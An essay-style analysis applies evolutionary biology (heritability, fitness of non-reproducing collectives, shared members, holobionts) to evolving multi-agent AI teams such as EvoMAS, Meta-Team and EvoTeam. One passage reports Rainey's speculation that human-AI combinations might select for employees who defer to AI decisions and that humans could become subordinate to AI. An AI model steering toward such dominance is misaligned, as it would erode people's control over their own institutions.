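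Geneticists measure heritability in two ways that reflect this difference. Broad-sense heritability counts all genetic differences and suits offspring that are exact copies. Narrow-sense heritability counts only effects that add up the same way in any combination, the ones we can rely on when offspring mix two parents' traits. Crossover in EvoMAS keeps one parent's communication structure whole but can separate prompts that worked well together, so heritability may be lower for crossed teams than for copied ones.

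### How luck in a single run weakens selection

Suppose we score many configurations on the same tasks. Their true averages have a variance of 4, and the scores of any one configuration vary from run to run with a variance of 12. Repeatability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between configurations:

repeatability of one run = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

Three quarters of the variation in single scores is therefore luck. If we average four runs of each configuration, the variance due to luck falls to 12/4 = 3:

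repeatability of a four-run average = 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57

If the offspring are exact copies and attempt the same tasks, we should expect heritability to equal repeatability. Suppose the engineers copy teams that scored one standard deviation above average. With single runs, those teams are 4 points above average, and their copies will be about 4 × 0.25 = 1 point above. With four-run averages, the chosen teams are only about 2.6 points above average, but their copies will be about 2.6 × 0.57 = 1.5 points above. Four-run averages take four times as many runs per team, so if the total number of runs is fixed, it might be better to test more teams.

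Researchers have begun to measure repeatability in real agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same formula, which it calls intraclass correlation, and reports how many runs of each configuration would bring the value to 0.8. In the example above, it would take twelve runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) repeated two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, and found that the stability of the results varied with task difficulty and model capability. We therefore cannot assume the same repeatability for every team.

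Noise can be small when a score covers many tasks. In three complete reruns of *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for one model and 0.70 for another, and the models kept their ranks. But the effect of this noise depends on how much the competitors differ. If rival teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of only half a point, noise of 1.21 points would lower repeatability to about 0.15.

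Animal breeders also use relatives to reduce noise. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an index Lush developed that gives more weight to a family's average when heritability is low. Engineers could judge a configuration partly by the scores of its close copies.

### Whether evolved teams keep their gains

*Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta-Team, a system in which agents review their work together after each task. A review can change an agent's own instructions, its notes on how much to rely on each team-mate, or the team's membership, organisation and shared rules. The notes and the organisation are clearly traits of the team, because they would be useless to an agent working alone.

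The starting team solved 40.8% of one set of software tasks, and the evolved team solved 53.9%. Hao and colleagues then blocked one kind of change at a time. The evolved team solved 48.5% without changes to individual instructions, 50.7% without the notes on team-mates, and 51.9% without changes to the organisation. So changes to the team mattered, though changes to individual agents mattered most.

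Hao and colleagues evolved each team on about 20 tasks, then froze it and tested it on others. Across nine sets of tasks, evolved teams averaged 62.7 points and starting teams 56.1. The gains on three of the nine were too small to rule out chance. Teams that had evolved on Python code also beat the starting team on C, C++ and Java. Another team evolved on tasks with 96,000 tokens of material and recruited two extra workers. It did best at every tested length up to 256,000 tokens except the shortest, 8,000. Cutting this team from six agents to two lowered its average success rate by 3.6 points.

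These tests don't measure heritability directly, because a frozen team that attempts new tasks is still the same team. They suggest that an exact copy would keep much of the improvement, but they don't show how much an edited copy would keep.

Hao and colleagues also repeated the evolution three times from scratch. On the software tasks, the evolved teams averaged 53.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the starting team averaged 42.7%. The gain was smaller on research questions (53.7 against 49.3) and on tasks with simulated apps (46.9% against 43.8%). The gain on the software tasks is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The small spread also means that the three evolved teams were about equally good, so selection among them would have little variation to act on.

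Hu and colleagues tested whether configurations evolved on one type of reasoning problem would work on a broader set. The best scored 44.1%, compared with 49.1% when the system evolved on the broader set directly. The researchers describe this as retaining up to 90% of the accuracy. The share of the improvement that carried over must be smaller, because a team that had never evolved would also have solved some of the problems.

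There is less evidence on new base models. Hao and colleagues tried Meta-Team with GPT-5.5, but they reran its evolution from the beginning. Their result shows that the method works with another model, but not that a finished team would keep its advantage if its model were replaced. Weng and colleagues did replace the model, but in a single agent. Their best evolved agent beat the original agent with every GPT and Claude model they tried, probably because the useful changes were mostly to its workflow and tools. A team might keep less of its advantage, since its notes on which members can be trusted with which tasks could become wrong when the models change.

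### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An agent can improve on average and still fail tasks it used to solve. Wang and colleagues evolved 16 agents, one for each combination of four methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks, and ran each final agent and its starting version eight times on every task. Eleven of the 16 improved their average success rate. But all 16 gained at least one task that the starting version had never solved, and lost at least one that it had solved, failing all eight attempts. One agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10 while its success rate rose by 5.2 points.

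Some of this turnover must be chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so even an unchanged agent would appear to gain and lose tasks. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "good at coding" as one trait that an agent either passes on or doesn't, because an offspring could match its parent's score while solving different tasks.

Gains carried over unevenly to new tasks. Ten of the 16 agents improved their success rate on tasks from the same benchmark that had not been used in their evolution. On a different benchmark, seven of the eight agents that had evolved on banking tasks solved fewer tasks than their starting versions, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once. Seven of the eight that had evolved on coding tasks solved more. Five of the eight that had evolved on coding tasks solved more tasks by this count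 but became less reliable.

### The slope that nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published a parent-offspring slope for agent teams. The closest data come from an experiment by Wang and colleagues with single agents. In each of four settings, they took four evolved agents and used the same procedure to produce three modified offspring from each agent. In all four settings, the offspring that improved most came from a parent other than the highest-scoring one. On banking tasks, the usual rules for choosing parents did worse than random choice at selecting the parent whose offspring improved most. On coding tasks, they selected that parent more than half the time.

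Improvement and heritability are different things, so this isn't necessarily evidence of low heritability. Suppose one parent scores 60 and its offspring average 61, while another scores 40 and its offspring average 50. The weaker parent's offspring improved more, but the better parent still had the better offspring, and the slope of offspring score against parent score is (61 − 50) / (60 − 40) = 0.55. Luck adds to the effect, because a parent that came top partly by chance will tend to have offspring that seem disappointing.

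Measuring the slope for teams wouldn't be hard. Engineers could take forty configurations that use the same base models, score each over several runs, and make a few edited copies of each, including the low-scoring ones. They would then score the copies in new runs on the same tasks.

The logs of EvoMAS may already contain suitable data, since parents and offspring attempt the same task. Anyone using them would have to compare teams within each task. Parents and offspring both score high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, so pooling the tasks would produce a steep slope even if the teams inherited nothing. Close relatives are also not independent observations. Pilgrim and colleagues found that the agents in each run of their simulated market became highly correlated through descent, so they treated the whole run, rather than each agent, as one observation. Likewise, we would learn a lot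 about a repair team from a hundred of its offspring, but very little about whether better teams have better offspring.

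## How should fitness be counted for collectives that rarely reproduce?

Measuring the slope of offspring on parents requires offspring, which some collectives rarely have. A company might run one repair team for five years, rewrite its prompts every month, give it twenty times as much work and never copy it, while dozens of rival teams are created and deleted. Its collective fitness 2 would be zero throughout, the same as a team deleted on its first day. Collective fitness 1 would count any agents the team gained, but a team can do twenty times the work with the same three roles.

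Biologists have trouble measuring the fitness of Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah. Its trunks share one root system, which covers more than 100 acres and is probably between 12,000 and 37,000 years old. Aspens can also reproduce by seed, but a count of Pando's seedlings would not reflect how large it has grown or how long it has survived.

### Counting growth

Van Valen (1976) argued in *Energy and Evolution* that biologists go wrong when they count individuals. Two grass seedlings might each spread across a field by sending out side shoots, which stay connected in one field but lose their connections in the other. The second seedling seems far fitter because its field contains many plants instead of one, yet the biological difference is trivial.

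He proposed counting energy instead. Trophic energy is the energy that organisms obtain from food or, in the case of plants, from sunlight. Van Valen divided what an organism or a species controls roughly as follows:

energy controlled = waste + body structure + reserves + maintenance + expansive energy

He equated fitness with expansive energy, the energy that remains for growth and reproduction. He estimated that it is about 2% of trophic energy for both modern humans and a palm, so by this measure the two species are about equally fit.

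Van Valen's definition makes growth a component of fitness alongside survival and reproduction. He called this component "expansion", meaning a change in the size of something that persists. A tree that grows into the canopy is gaining on its shaded neighbours even if it never sets seed, although other plants will control its energy after it dies. Expansion matters more for groups, because they can last indefinitely. One of his examples was a projection that the genes for blood group A would fall from 21.5% to 20.5% of the human total in about 35 years. The projected fall was due to differences in population growth rather than any effect of the blood groups, since those genes were uncommon in most of the large populations that were growing fast. No population had to die out or found another.

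The result also depends on how far ahead we look. Van Valen's general definition of fitness is

*F* = ∫ *e*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

where *e*(*t*) is the expansive energy we expect the unit to have at future time *t*, and *w*(*t*) is the weight we give to that time. He would have let the weight decline slowly, but he called the choice arbitrary. In a later paper, *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), he wrote that short-term evolution tends to maximise expected gains, while avoiding extinction matters more in the long term. The two often conflict, so he thought that no concept of fitness could be both general and precise.

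We can use expansion without accepting the theory about energy. Simpson, Halling and Leventhal (2024) point out in *Levels of selection and macroevolution in organisms, colonies, and species* that the growth of a group is just the multiplication of its members, seen from one level up. If someone copies every agent in a team of three and keeps all six together, the agents have multiplied and the team has expanded. In *Stylopoma*, a colonial sea animal, the small units that make up a colony no longer pass on their individual differences, although colonies still pass on theirs. The units keep multiplying, but the main evolutionary effect of this is that the colony gets bigger.

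For agent teams, the closest equivalent of trophic energy is probably computing time, or the money to buy it. We would have to subtract waste and maintenance, as Van Valen does, because otherwise a team that needed ten times as much computing time for the same repairs would look ten times as fit.

### Counting survival

Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, proposed assessing fitness by how well lineages persist compared with one another. The idea came from clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems. According to Wasatch Magazine, Bouchard thinks aspens like Pando show that evolutionary theory should focus on variation and persistence instead of population and reproduction. Growth still matters on this view because, in Wikipedia's summary of his argument, clonal growth helps Pando exclude other organisms. Van Valen would count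 the energy that Pando's hundred acres supply for growth as fitness in itself, whereas for Bouchard the acres matter because they help explain how Pando has persisted for thousands of years.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle took the idea furthest, to the whole living world. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life on Earth helps to keep the planet habitable. Most Darwinians rejected it because there is only one biosphere and it does not reproduce. Doolittle asked them to imagine many planets whose biospheres neither compete nor reproduce. Some biospheres die out early. The survivors are more likely to have features that help them last, and the longer they last, the more time they have to acquire more such features. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle presents this as one of three ways to extend Lewontin's conditions so that Gaia might make sense. The other two are to treat the relation of part to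 whole as a kind of reproduction, and to extend the gene's-eye view of evolution. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) tested selection by survival alone in a simple model and found that it can raise a biosphere's chance of surviving.

### What survival alone can build

Godfrey-Smith objects that this is at best a weak Darwinian process. If nothing reproduces, one type can become more common only because others disappear. Suppose that 1,000 collectives never reproduce, and that half have a 0.99 probability of surviving each period and half have a 0.97 probability. After 100 periods, about 183 of the sturdier type and 24 of the other should remain. The sturdier type has risen from half of the population to nearly nine tenths, but it has fewer members than at the start, and nothing new has appeared.

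Reproduction matters most for adaptations that take several steps. Suppose that in a population of a thousand collectives, an improvement turns up in one collective in a thousand, and a second improvement, which works only in combination with the first, is just as rare. Without reproduction, about one collective gets the first improvement, and its chance of also getting the second is one in a thousand. If it could reproduce until its copies filled the population, we would expect one of the copies to get the second. Okasha makes a similar point about buildings. Some are more likely to be demolished than others, but this doesn't lead to better-adapted buildings, and he calls this sort of selection "not very interesting".

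In his reply, Doolittle accepts that selection at lower levels may have to produce the traits that help a biosphere survive. For example, microbes exchange genes partly because viruses and other mobile pieces of DNA spread that way. The exchange also lets microbial communities adjust quickly to drastic changes, which may help a biosphere survive. Selection on the mobile DNA would then explain how gene exchange arose, and the survival of biospheres would explain why it is common among old biospheres.

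Another reply uses a chemostat, a vessel that takes in fresh broth and drains off cells at the same rate. Each cell present at a given moment can be treated as the founder of a clone, which consists of that cell and all its descendants. Clones disappear as their last cells drain away, until only one is left. The clones have only grown or died out, but the surviving clone may have accumulated many useful mutations. We can describe this as cells reproducing at different rates or as clones lasting for different times. The example shows that a collective can become well adapted without having offspring. But it works because cells reproduce inside the clone, so it doesn't help with collectives whose parts stay the same.

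Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, describe a different source of improvement. If new arrangements keep appearing and the better ones last longer, the existing arrangements can improve over time without inheritance. They offer this as a description of such systems that leaves ordinary Darwinian explanations in place. Without growth or reproduction at some level, they expect the changes to be mostly temporary. They also insist that several arrangements must exist side by side, so the approach doesn't suit something unique, such as the biosphere. That requirement seems right, but it excludes the case Doolittle most wanted to explain, unless we count biospheres on other planets.

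*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes selection by survival from sequential selection, in which a system repeatedly breaks down and reorganises until it reaches an arrangement that lasts. Sequential selection needs only one system, but it is closer to trial and error than to competition.

The objection is mostly correct about where adaptations come from, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring persistence. Engineers or other programs adapt an agent team by rewriting prompts and changing roles, so a team that never reproduces can become very good at its job. Its survival may help explain why it is still running, but we would need to look at its redesigns to explain why it works so well.

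### One collective that grows and one that copies itself

An invented example shows how far the different counts can disagree. Two collectives, P and R, start with the same number of members.

- P never reproduces. In each period it survives with probability 0.99, and it grows by 3% if it survives.
- R always stays the same size. In each period it dies with probability 0.10 and, independently, founds a copy of itself with probability 0.12. The copies have the same chances.

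The expected number of members grows by about 2% per period for both P (a factor of 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.0197) and R (0.90 + 0.12 = 1.02). The table shows the expected outcome for each founder after 100 periods.

| Count | P | R | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, as a multiple of the starting number | 7.0 | 7.2 | How much of the future membership will come from each? |
| Living collectives | 0.37 | 7.2 | How many separate collectives will there be? |
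| Chance that the founder still exists | 37% | 0.003% | Will this particular collective last? |
| Chance that the founder or any descendant still exists | 37% | 21% | Will anything remain of the line? |

R and P are almost tied when we count members, but R is about twenty times as successful when we count collectives. Measuring collective fitness 2 over a lifetime makes the gap look even wider, because R lives for ten periods on average and founds 1.2 copies, while P lives for a hundred and founds none.

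P scores higher on persistence at this point, whether we count only the founder or the whole line. But after about 165 periods, R's line becomes more likely to survive than P's. P's chance of survival keeps falling towards zero, while R's levels off at about 19%, because a line that gets through its early periods usually has enough copies to survive the loss of a few. Anyone who measures fitness by persistence therefore has to choose when to measure it, just as Van Valen had to choose his weights.

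The outcomes behind these averages also differ greatly. A P that survives for 100 periods has grown to 19 times its original size, while the R lines that survive contain about 35 collectives on average. If one bad decision could ruin a collective, the members of the R line would be safer, provided that the same decision didn't ruin all the copies at once.

P and R can't stay tied in members if P has a maximum size. If P stops growing at twenty times its starting number, it reaches that limit just after period 100, and its expected membership then falls by 1% per period. By period 200, P's expected membership would be 2.7 times its starting number, compared with 52 times for R if R still had room to spread. R would then be fitter by the count of members too, as we would expect from Bourrat's argument about collectives of limited size.

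For AI teams, I would use more than one of these counts. A company that rents out computers and wants to forecast demand should count members or, better, the computing they use. A customer who wants the same supplier in ten years should look at persistence. To know whether selection among teams could produce better teams, we need to know how many collectives are living and where they came from, because selection among collectives can't happen if there is only one P, however large.

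### AI systems that persist without descendants

Most large AI systems look more like P than R. Rainey described them as showing persistence without descent. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he compares their development to Lamarckian inheritance, because developers build what a system has gained into its next version, and he calls this change non-Darwinian. That is fair for a single system that its developers keep retraining. It fits less well if they train several variants and keep only the best, because that would involve some selection before each release.

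Rainey is mainly interested in whether people and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual. He and the biologist Michael Hochberg had earlier asked, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), whether growing interdependence could lead to one. Humans shape AI, which then shapes what humans think and do. They compared this with the origin of the eukaryotic cell, the complex type of cell found in animals and plants, which began as a union of two microbes (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). They suggested that people could become components of an entity that AI coordinates. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea speculative but lists some early mechanisms, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and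 their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

One group can depend on another without the two reproducing together. People in cities depend completely on farms, but a city and its farms don't have joint offspring. The 2026 paper describes three routes and examines whether the combination of humans and AI would itself reproduce in each.

1. AI systems persist without reproducing, but change the conditions in which people live and have children. They would act as a scaffold, like the reeds that gave bacterial mats a life cycle. If institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems, selection would begin to affect the combination. But the combination itself would still have no offspring.
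2. AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with people. The partners' interests could conflict, so the partnership would need ways to punish cheating or to choose good partners, as many symbioses in nature do.
3. AI becomes part of what children inherit from their parents. In Rainey's simplest example, institutions make sure that each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. This needs no change to human genes, only a dependable rule for passing the system on.

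In the second and third routes, pairs of humans and AI systems could have parents, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate for a transition in which a lineage itself produces a new component and then makes it part of its own reproduction.

Heritability is a problem for the third route. A human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years, but developers now replace AI models within months. If a provider moved every family to the same new model each time, a child's AI system might soon be no more similar to the parents' system than to a stranger's. Families could still pass on some differences through stored records and settings, and Rainey includes accumulated information among the things a child might inherit. It is hard to say whether those differences would be enough for selection to act on.

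Rainey's example of businesses seems more likely to happen soon. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. If an AI system held a firm's routines, training and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system to a new site, hire new people, and get a firm that resembled the old one. In our example's terms, this would turn a P into an R. Rainey expects that competition would then favour the combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and that these would tend to keep the employees who went along with the AI system's decisions.

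He also warns that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in charge. One of the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell gave rise to its nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could likewise end up subordinate to the AI they made. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the paper doesn't predict such a transition and only describes how we could recognise one.

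### Is an updated team the same team?

To count the offspring of an agent team that its owners update in place, we have to decide whether each update changes the team or replaces it. Let *s* be the probability that a collective survives a period, and let *b* be the average number of new collectives it leaves. Suppose the owners of an agent team P update it at the end of every period.

| | Same team after an update | New team after an update |
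|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.99 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.99 |
| *s* + *b* | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected life in periods | 100 | 1 |

If we call each version a new team, collective fitness 2 for one period rises from 0 to 0.99 and a measure based on lifespan falls, even though the team and its work haven't changed. The sum of survivors and offspring is the same in both columns, because a version that ends and leaves one successor changes the number of teams no more than a version that carries on. It is therefore safer to count survivors and offspring together when teams change often. We counted the P and R collectives this way to get 0.99 and 1.02.

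Counting all the versions that descend from a team would be worse. If owners updated one team fifty times in a year and an equally good team twice, the first would have fifty descendants and the second would have two, yet there would still be one of each team at the end of the year. Godfrey-Smith considers applying a Darwinian description to things that don't reproduce "a very artificial extension of the theory", and counting versions would be an example. Thomas and colleagues' requirement that arrangements exist side by side also rules out this count, because version 12 never competes with version 11 if it replaces it.

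For most purposes, then, I think we should treat an updated team as the same team. The first of two exceptions is when the owners keep the old version running alongside the new one. There are then two teams, which can gain or lose work separately, so *s* + *b* is 2 for that period. An archived old version is harder to classify. It may never run again, but the owners could restore it if the update failed, so it is a little like a dormant seed.

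The second exception is an update that comes from another team. Suppose the owners of a repair team replace its whole configuration with a copy of a rival's, but keep the team's name and customers. The company's accounts would show one team that has worked without a break for five years. If we follow the configurations, however, the old team has died and the rival has gained an offspring, and second-kind selection consists of such events. A partial replacement could have two parents, for example if the prompts came from the rival and the written memory from the old team. To tell these cases apart later, the owners would need to record where each part of an update came from and whether the old version kept running.

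## What if an agent belongs to several teams?

An update can combine parts from two parent teams, and two teams can also share a part at the same time. A company with one excellent reviewer might have it check code for two repair teams. If engineers then copy the reviewer, it is unclear which team's offspring the copies are.

The usual formulas (collective fitness 1, the Price equation for groups and contextual analysis) all assume that every member belongs to exactly one collective, so they don't allow for an agent that belongs to several teams.

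### Counting the same agent twice

Suppose agent *a* works only for team 1, agent *b* works only for team 2, and agent *x* works for both. Engineers make one copy of *a*, four of *x* and one of *b*. The three agents leave (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2 copies on average. Each team's collective fitness 1 is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so the mean across teams is also 2.5. That mean is too high because *x*, the most copied agent, counts twice. If *x* had been the least copied, the mean would have been too low.

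The same mistake distorts measurements of how traits spread. Suppose only *x* has a heritable habit of running the tests twice, and the copies replace the originals. The habit spreads from one agent in three to four in six, a rise of 33 percentage points. If we add up the two teams' figures instead, it appears to spread from two memberships in four to eight copies in ten, a rise of 30 points that starts from 50% instead of the correct 33%.

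We can correct this by counting *x* as half a member of each team. Each team then has 1.5 members, which leave 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 copies, so both averages are 2. In general,

collective fitness 1 = Σ*vᵢwᵢ* / Σ*vᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the number of copies agent *i* leaves and *vᵢ* is the share of the agent that belongs to this team. If each agent's shares add up to 1 and we weight teams by their size, the population mean always comes out right. Unfortunately, it does so however we divide *x*.

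| Share of *x* in team 1 | Share of *x* in team 2 | Average for team 1 | Average for team 2 | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2 |

Either team can look fitter, depending on the shares we use, and we can't choose the shares by checking that the mean is correct. Working time is an obvious basis, but it may not match the reasons for copying. If *x* divided its time equally, but the engineers made all four copies because of its work for team 1, we could count *x* as half a member of each team and credit all four copies to team 1. Team 1 would then have 5 copies from 1.5 members, an average of 3.3, and team 2 would have 1 copy from 1.5 members, an average of 0.7.

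Collective fitness 2 avoids this problem, because if engineers copy a team's configuration twice, the team has two offspring even if its members also belong to other teams. But sharing agents weakens the link between the two counts. A copied configuration can name the same *x* without creating another *x*, so teams can multiply while the number of agents stays the same. Three agents could in principle staff a thousand teams, each with 0.003 of a member. The argument that the two counts must agree in the long run relied on groups having a minimum size, and when teams share agents, the only minimum comes from how much work an agent can do.

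### Pupils with two teachers

Education researchers have the same difficulty with pupils who have several teachers. Leckie (2019), in *Multiple membership multilevel models*, describes the usual solution, which we can write as

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*p* + Σ*vⱼuⱼ* + *e*

Here *y* is a pupil's score, *p* is a characteristic of the pupil, such as an earlier mark, *uⱼ* is the effect of teacher *j*, *vⱼ* is that teacher's share of the pupil's lessons, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. If a pupil has two lessons a week from teacher A and three from teacher B, the teachers' shares are 0.4 and 0.6. If A's effect were ten points and B's were zero, the pupil would gain four points.

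For agents, *y* could be the number of copies an agent leaves and *uⱼ* the effect of working in team *j*. We could also extend contextual analysis to shared agents by replacing the group's trait with a weighted average of that trait over all the agent's teams, as Leckie recommends for the traits of teachers. Assigning each pupil to a single teacher makes teachers seem less important than they are, and assigning *x* to team 1 alone would probably make teams seem less important too.

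The analyst sets the shares, because the model doesn't estimate them. The software described in *Advanced Bayesian Multilevel Modeling with the R Package brms* (2017) uses equal shares unless the user supplies others. In *Assessment of Multiple Membership Multilevel Models*, Durrant, Vassallo and Smith (2018) simulated surveys in which a person's willingness to take part depended on both a current and a previous interviewer. They recommend comparing how well several sets of shares fit the data instead of fixing one in advance. Some researchers had reported that their results hardly changed with the shares, but Durrant and colleagues suspect that those researchers tried only shares close to the correct ones.

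Engineers could follow this advice by ranking their teams under several plausible divisions of *x*. A team that stays ahead under all of them is probably better. But these models only estimate how teams affect their members' success, which is what studying first-kind selection requires. They can't make up for a missing line of descent between teams.

### Cooperation in overlapping groups

People also belong to several groups at once, such as a workplace, a neighbourhood and a club. *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009) models how behaviour spreads in such a society. In the model, people who imitate someone successful may also copy that person's memberships. An employee who admires a colleague might adopt her working habits and join her running club.

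The model works as follows:

1. There are *N* individuals and *M* groups, which the model calls sets. Each individual belongs to exactly *K* sets.
2. Two individuals interact once for every set they share. In each interaction, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, and a defector does nothing.
3. Each individual in the next round copies someone from the last, with a preference for those who did well, and takes on both their behaviour and their memberships.
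4. Occasionally, an individual picks its behaviour or its sets at random instead.

If the population is large and the game has only a small effect on success, cooperators are more common than defectors when

*b*/*c* > (*z* − *h*)/(*g* − *h*)

- *z* is the average number of sets that two random individuals share.
- *g* is the same average, except that a pair counts as zero if the two behave differently.
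- *h* involves three random individuals. It is the average number of sets that the first two share, counting as zero unless the second and third behave alike.

If individuals who shared a set always behaved alike, *g* would equal *z*, and cooperation would need only a benefit greater than its cost. The less cooperators cluster together, the larger the benefit has to be. Clustering depends on how often individuals try new sets. If they rarely do, everyone ends up in the same sets, and if they do it constantly, clusters break up too soon. At the best rate, and with many more sets than memberships, the smallest sufficient ratio is approximately

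*b*/*c* = 1 + 2√(*K*/*M*)

With 100 sets and each individual in one set, a benefit of about 1.2 times the cost is enough for cooperation. More memberships make cooperation harder, because cooperators meet more defectors. But more memberships make it easier if cooperators help only those who share several sets with them. The table gives the smallest benefit-to-cost ratios that are enough for cooperation with 100 individuals and ten sets.

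| Memberships each | Shared sets required before helping | Smallest *b*/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.94 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.16 |

Ten sets give 45 possible pairs and 252 possible combinations of five. Cooperators who help only those who belong to the same five sets therefore form a much more exclusive group than any single set. Similarly, an agent that shares useful findings with everyone in all its teams may help many agents that give nothing back, so it might do better to share only with those it meets in several teams. This would matter for selection only if engineers copied agents based on their individual performance.

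Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, deny that this is group selection, because individuals cluster but there is "no second level of selection". They are right about the second kind of multilevel selection, since successful sets gain members but never found new sets. But D. S. Wilson's temporary groups don't found new groups either, and they also favour altruists by bringing them together, so an advocate of the first kind could reasonably count both models as examples of it. In a later model, from *Evolving synergetic interactions*, sets break up at a rate that depends on who is in them, so some mixtures last longer than others. A set that breaks up loses one member and takes in another at random, but sets still have no offspring.

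### Hosts that share their microbes

Biologists have argued at length about holobionts, a case where members move between collectives. A holobiont is an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it. Zilber-Rosenberg and Rosenberg proposed in 2008 that holobionts are units of selection. Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, agree that some are. For example, *Buchnera* bacteria give aphids nutrients and pass directly from mother to young, and both partners have features that make sense only as adaptations for the pair. But many gut microbes come from the surroundings or from unrelated hosts, so Moran and Sloan think nobody should assume joint selection without evidence.

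How a microbe is transmitted determines what it gains from helping its host. Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, explains that a directly inherited microbe does well when its host has many young. Without direct inheritance, a microbe benefits from its host's survival but not from its host's reproduction. If microbes also come and go during the host's life, they benefit less from its survival, and their success may depend mostly on outcompeting other microbes.

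*Getting the Hologenome Concept Right* replies that the critics attacked a narrower idea, since the concept never required microbes to be inherited or holobionts to be the main unit of selection. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being an "interactor", which means meeting the environment as a whole, from reproducing as a whole. The Hawaiian bobtail squid and its glowing bacteria could together be an interactor even though the bacteria often reproduce outside the squid. The encyclopedia also cites models in which mutual benefit evolves without strict inheritance. These are good arguments for treating holobionts as interactors, but collective fitness 2 needs parents and offspring. Even *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years*, which supports the concept, calls the transfer of microbes between generations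 the concept's most contentious principle.

Young animals can also resemble their parents without receiving their parents' microbes. They inherit genes that influence which microbes can colonise them, which Hurst calls indirect heredity. Agent teams could do the same if their configuration, instead of naming a reviewer, contained the rule "from the pool, take the reviewer that has missed the fewest faults". A copy of the team might use a different reviewer, but it would inherit the rule, so selection among teams could favour the rule without favouring any particular agent.

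Some microbes live with a host only part of the time. *What is the hologenome concept of evolution?* gives the example of microbes that alternate between a whale's skin and the open sea, and describes the theory for such cases as "in its infancy".

### Three kinds of sharing

The reviewer in the opening example is one running agent that serves two teams, which is the case that causes double counting. The agent can carry memories from one team to the other, so a bad habit it picks up in team 1 may soon cause failures in team 2. It can also survive the end of either team, so its interests (meaning what gets it copied) can differ from both teams' interests.

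More often, teams use separate copies of one agent. If engineers copy the repair team's reviewer into forty other teams, each new team has its own reviewer, and the ordinary formulas work. Selection among the teams can make this version of the reviewer more or less common. But if all the copies take their updates from one master file, we should treat them as a single shared agent for anything the file controls.

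A base model used by every team is not a member of any team. It has no role in a particular team and receives no messages from team-mates, so assigning each team a fraction of it would be pointless. Selection among teams cannot act on it because all the teams use the same model, but sharing it makes them less independent of one another.

### Rules that stay and skills that travel

Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTeam*, designed a system that stores what agents learn separately from what teams learn. (They are not the group that built Evolving Agent Teams.) EvoTeam has one pool of agents and a library of teams. Each team has a description of the work it suits and a roster of agents from the pool, and an agent can be on many rosters. For each task, the system does the following:

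1. It looks for a suitable team in the library. If there isn't one, it puts together a provisional team from the pool.
2. A "Chairman" recruits agents from the team's roster and divides up the work.
3. The agents do the work with their own skills and consult the team's rules on how to coordinate, such as what to pass on to whom.
4. The system reviews the records and can revise the roster, the team's rules and each agent's skills.

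EvoTeam's agents carry their skills from one team to the next, but not the team's rules. If a provisional team isn't added to the library, the system discards its rules, but its agents keep their new skills. Every roster refers to the same stored agent, so an improvement to that agent reaches all of its teams. The agents are therefore shared members, even though the system works through its training tasks one at a time.

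The researchers kept rules separate because a rule that helps one team may harm another. In one example, a team that had learned to diagnose faults had a rule that the file agent should report to the planner and finish. If the team kept this rule when its job was to write new code, it could stop before any agent had written or tested the code.

EvoTeam and Meta-Team, a system by Hao and colleagues, both evolved on a shuffled mixture of 116 tasks from four benchmarks and were then tested on other tasks. EvoTeam averaged 59.6 points and Meta-Team 55.6. When the systems evolved separately for each type of task, EvoTeam averaged 58.9 and Meta-Team 58.3. EvoTeam's advantage therefore came mostly from coping better with mixed tasks, as we would expect if keeping rules separate helped.

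Removing the rules lowered EvoTeam's score by 10 points on GAIA, a set of research questions, and by 8.75 on tasks with simulated apps. Removing the reusable teams as well lowered the scores by another 6 and 2.5 points. The rules mattered less for coding, and on one set of coding tasks EvoTeam scored slightly higher without them (66.4 against 65.7).

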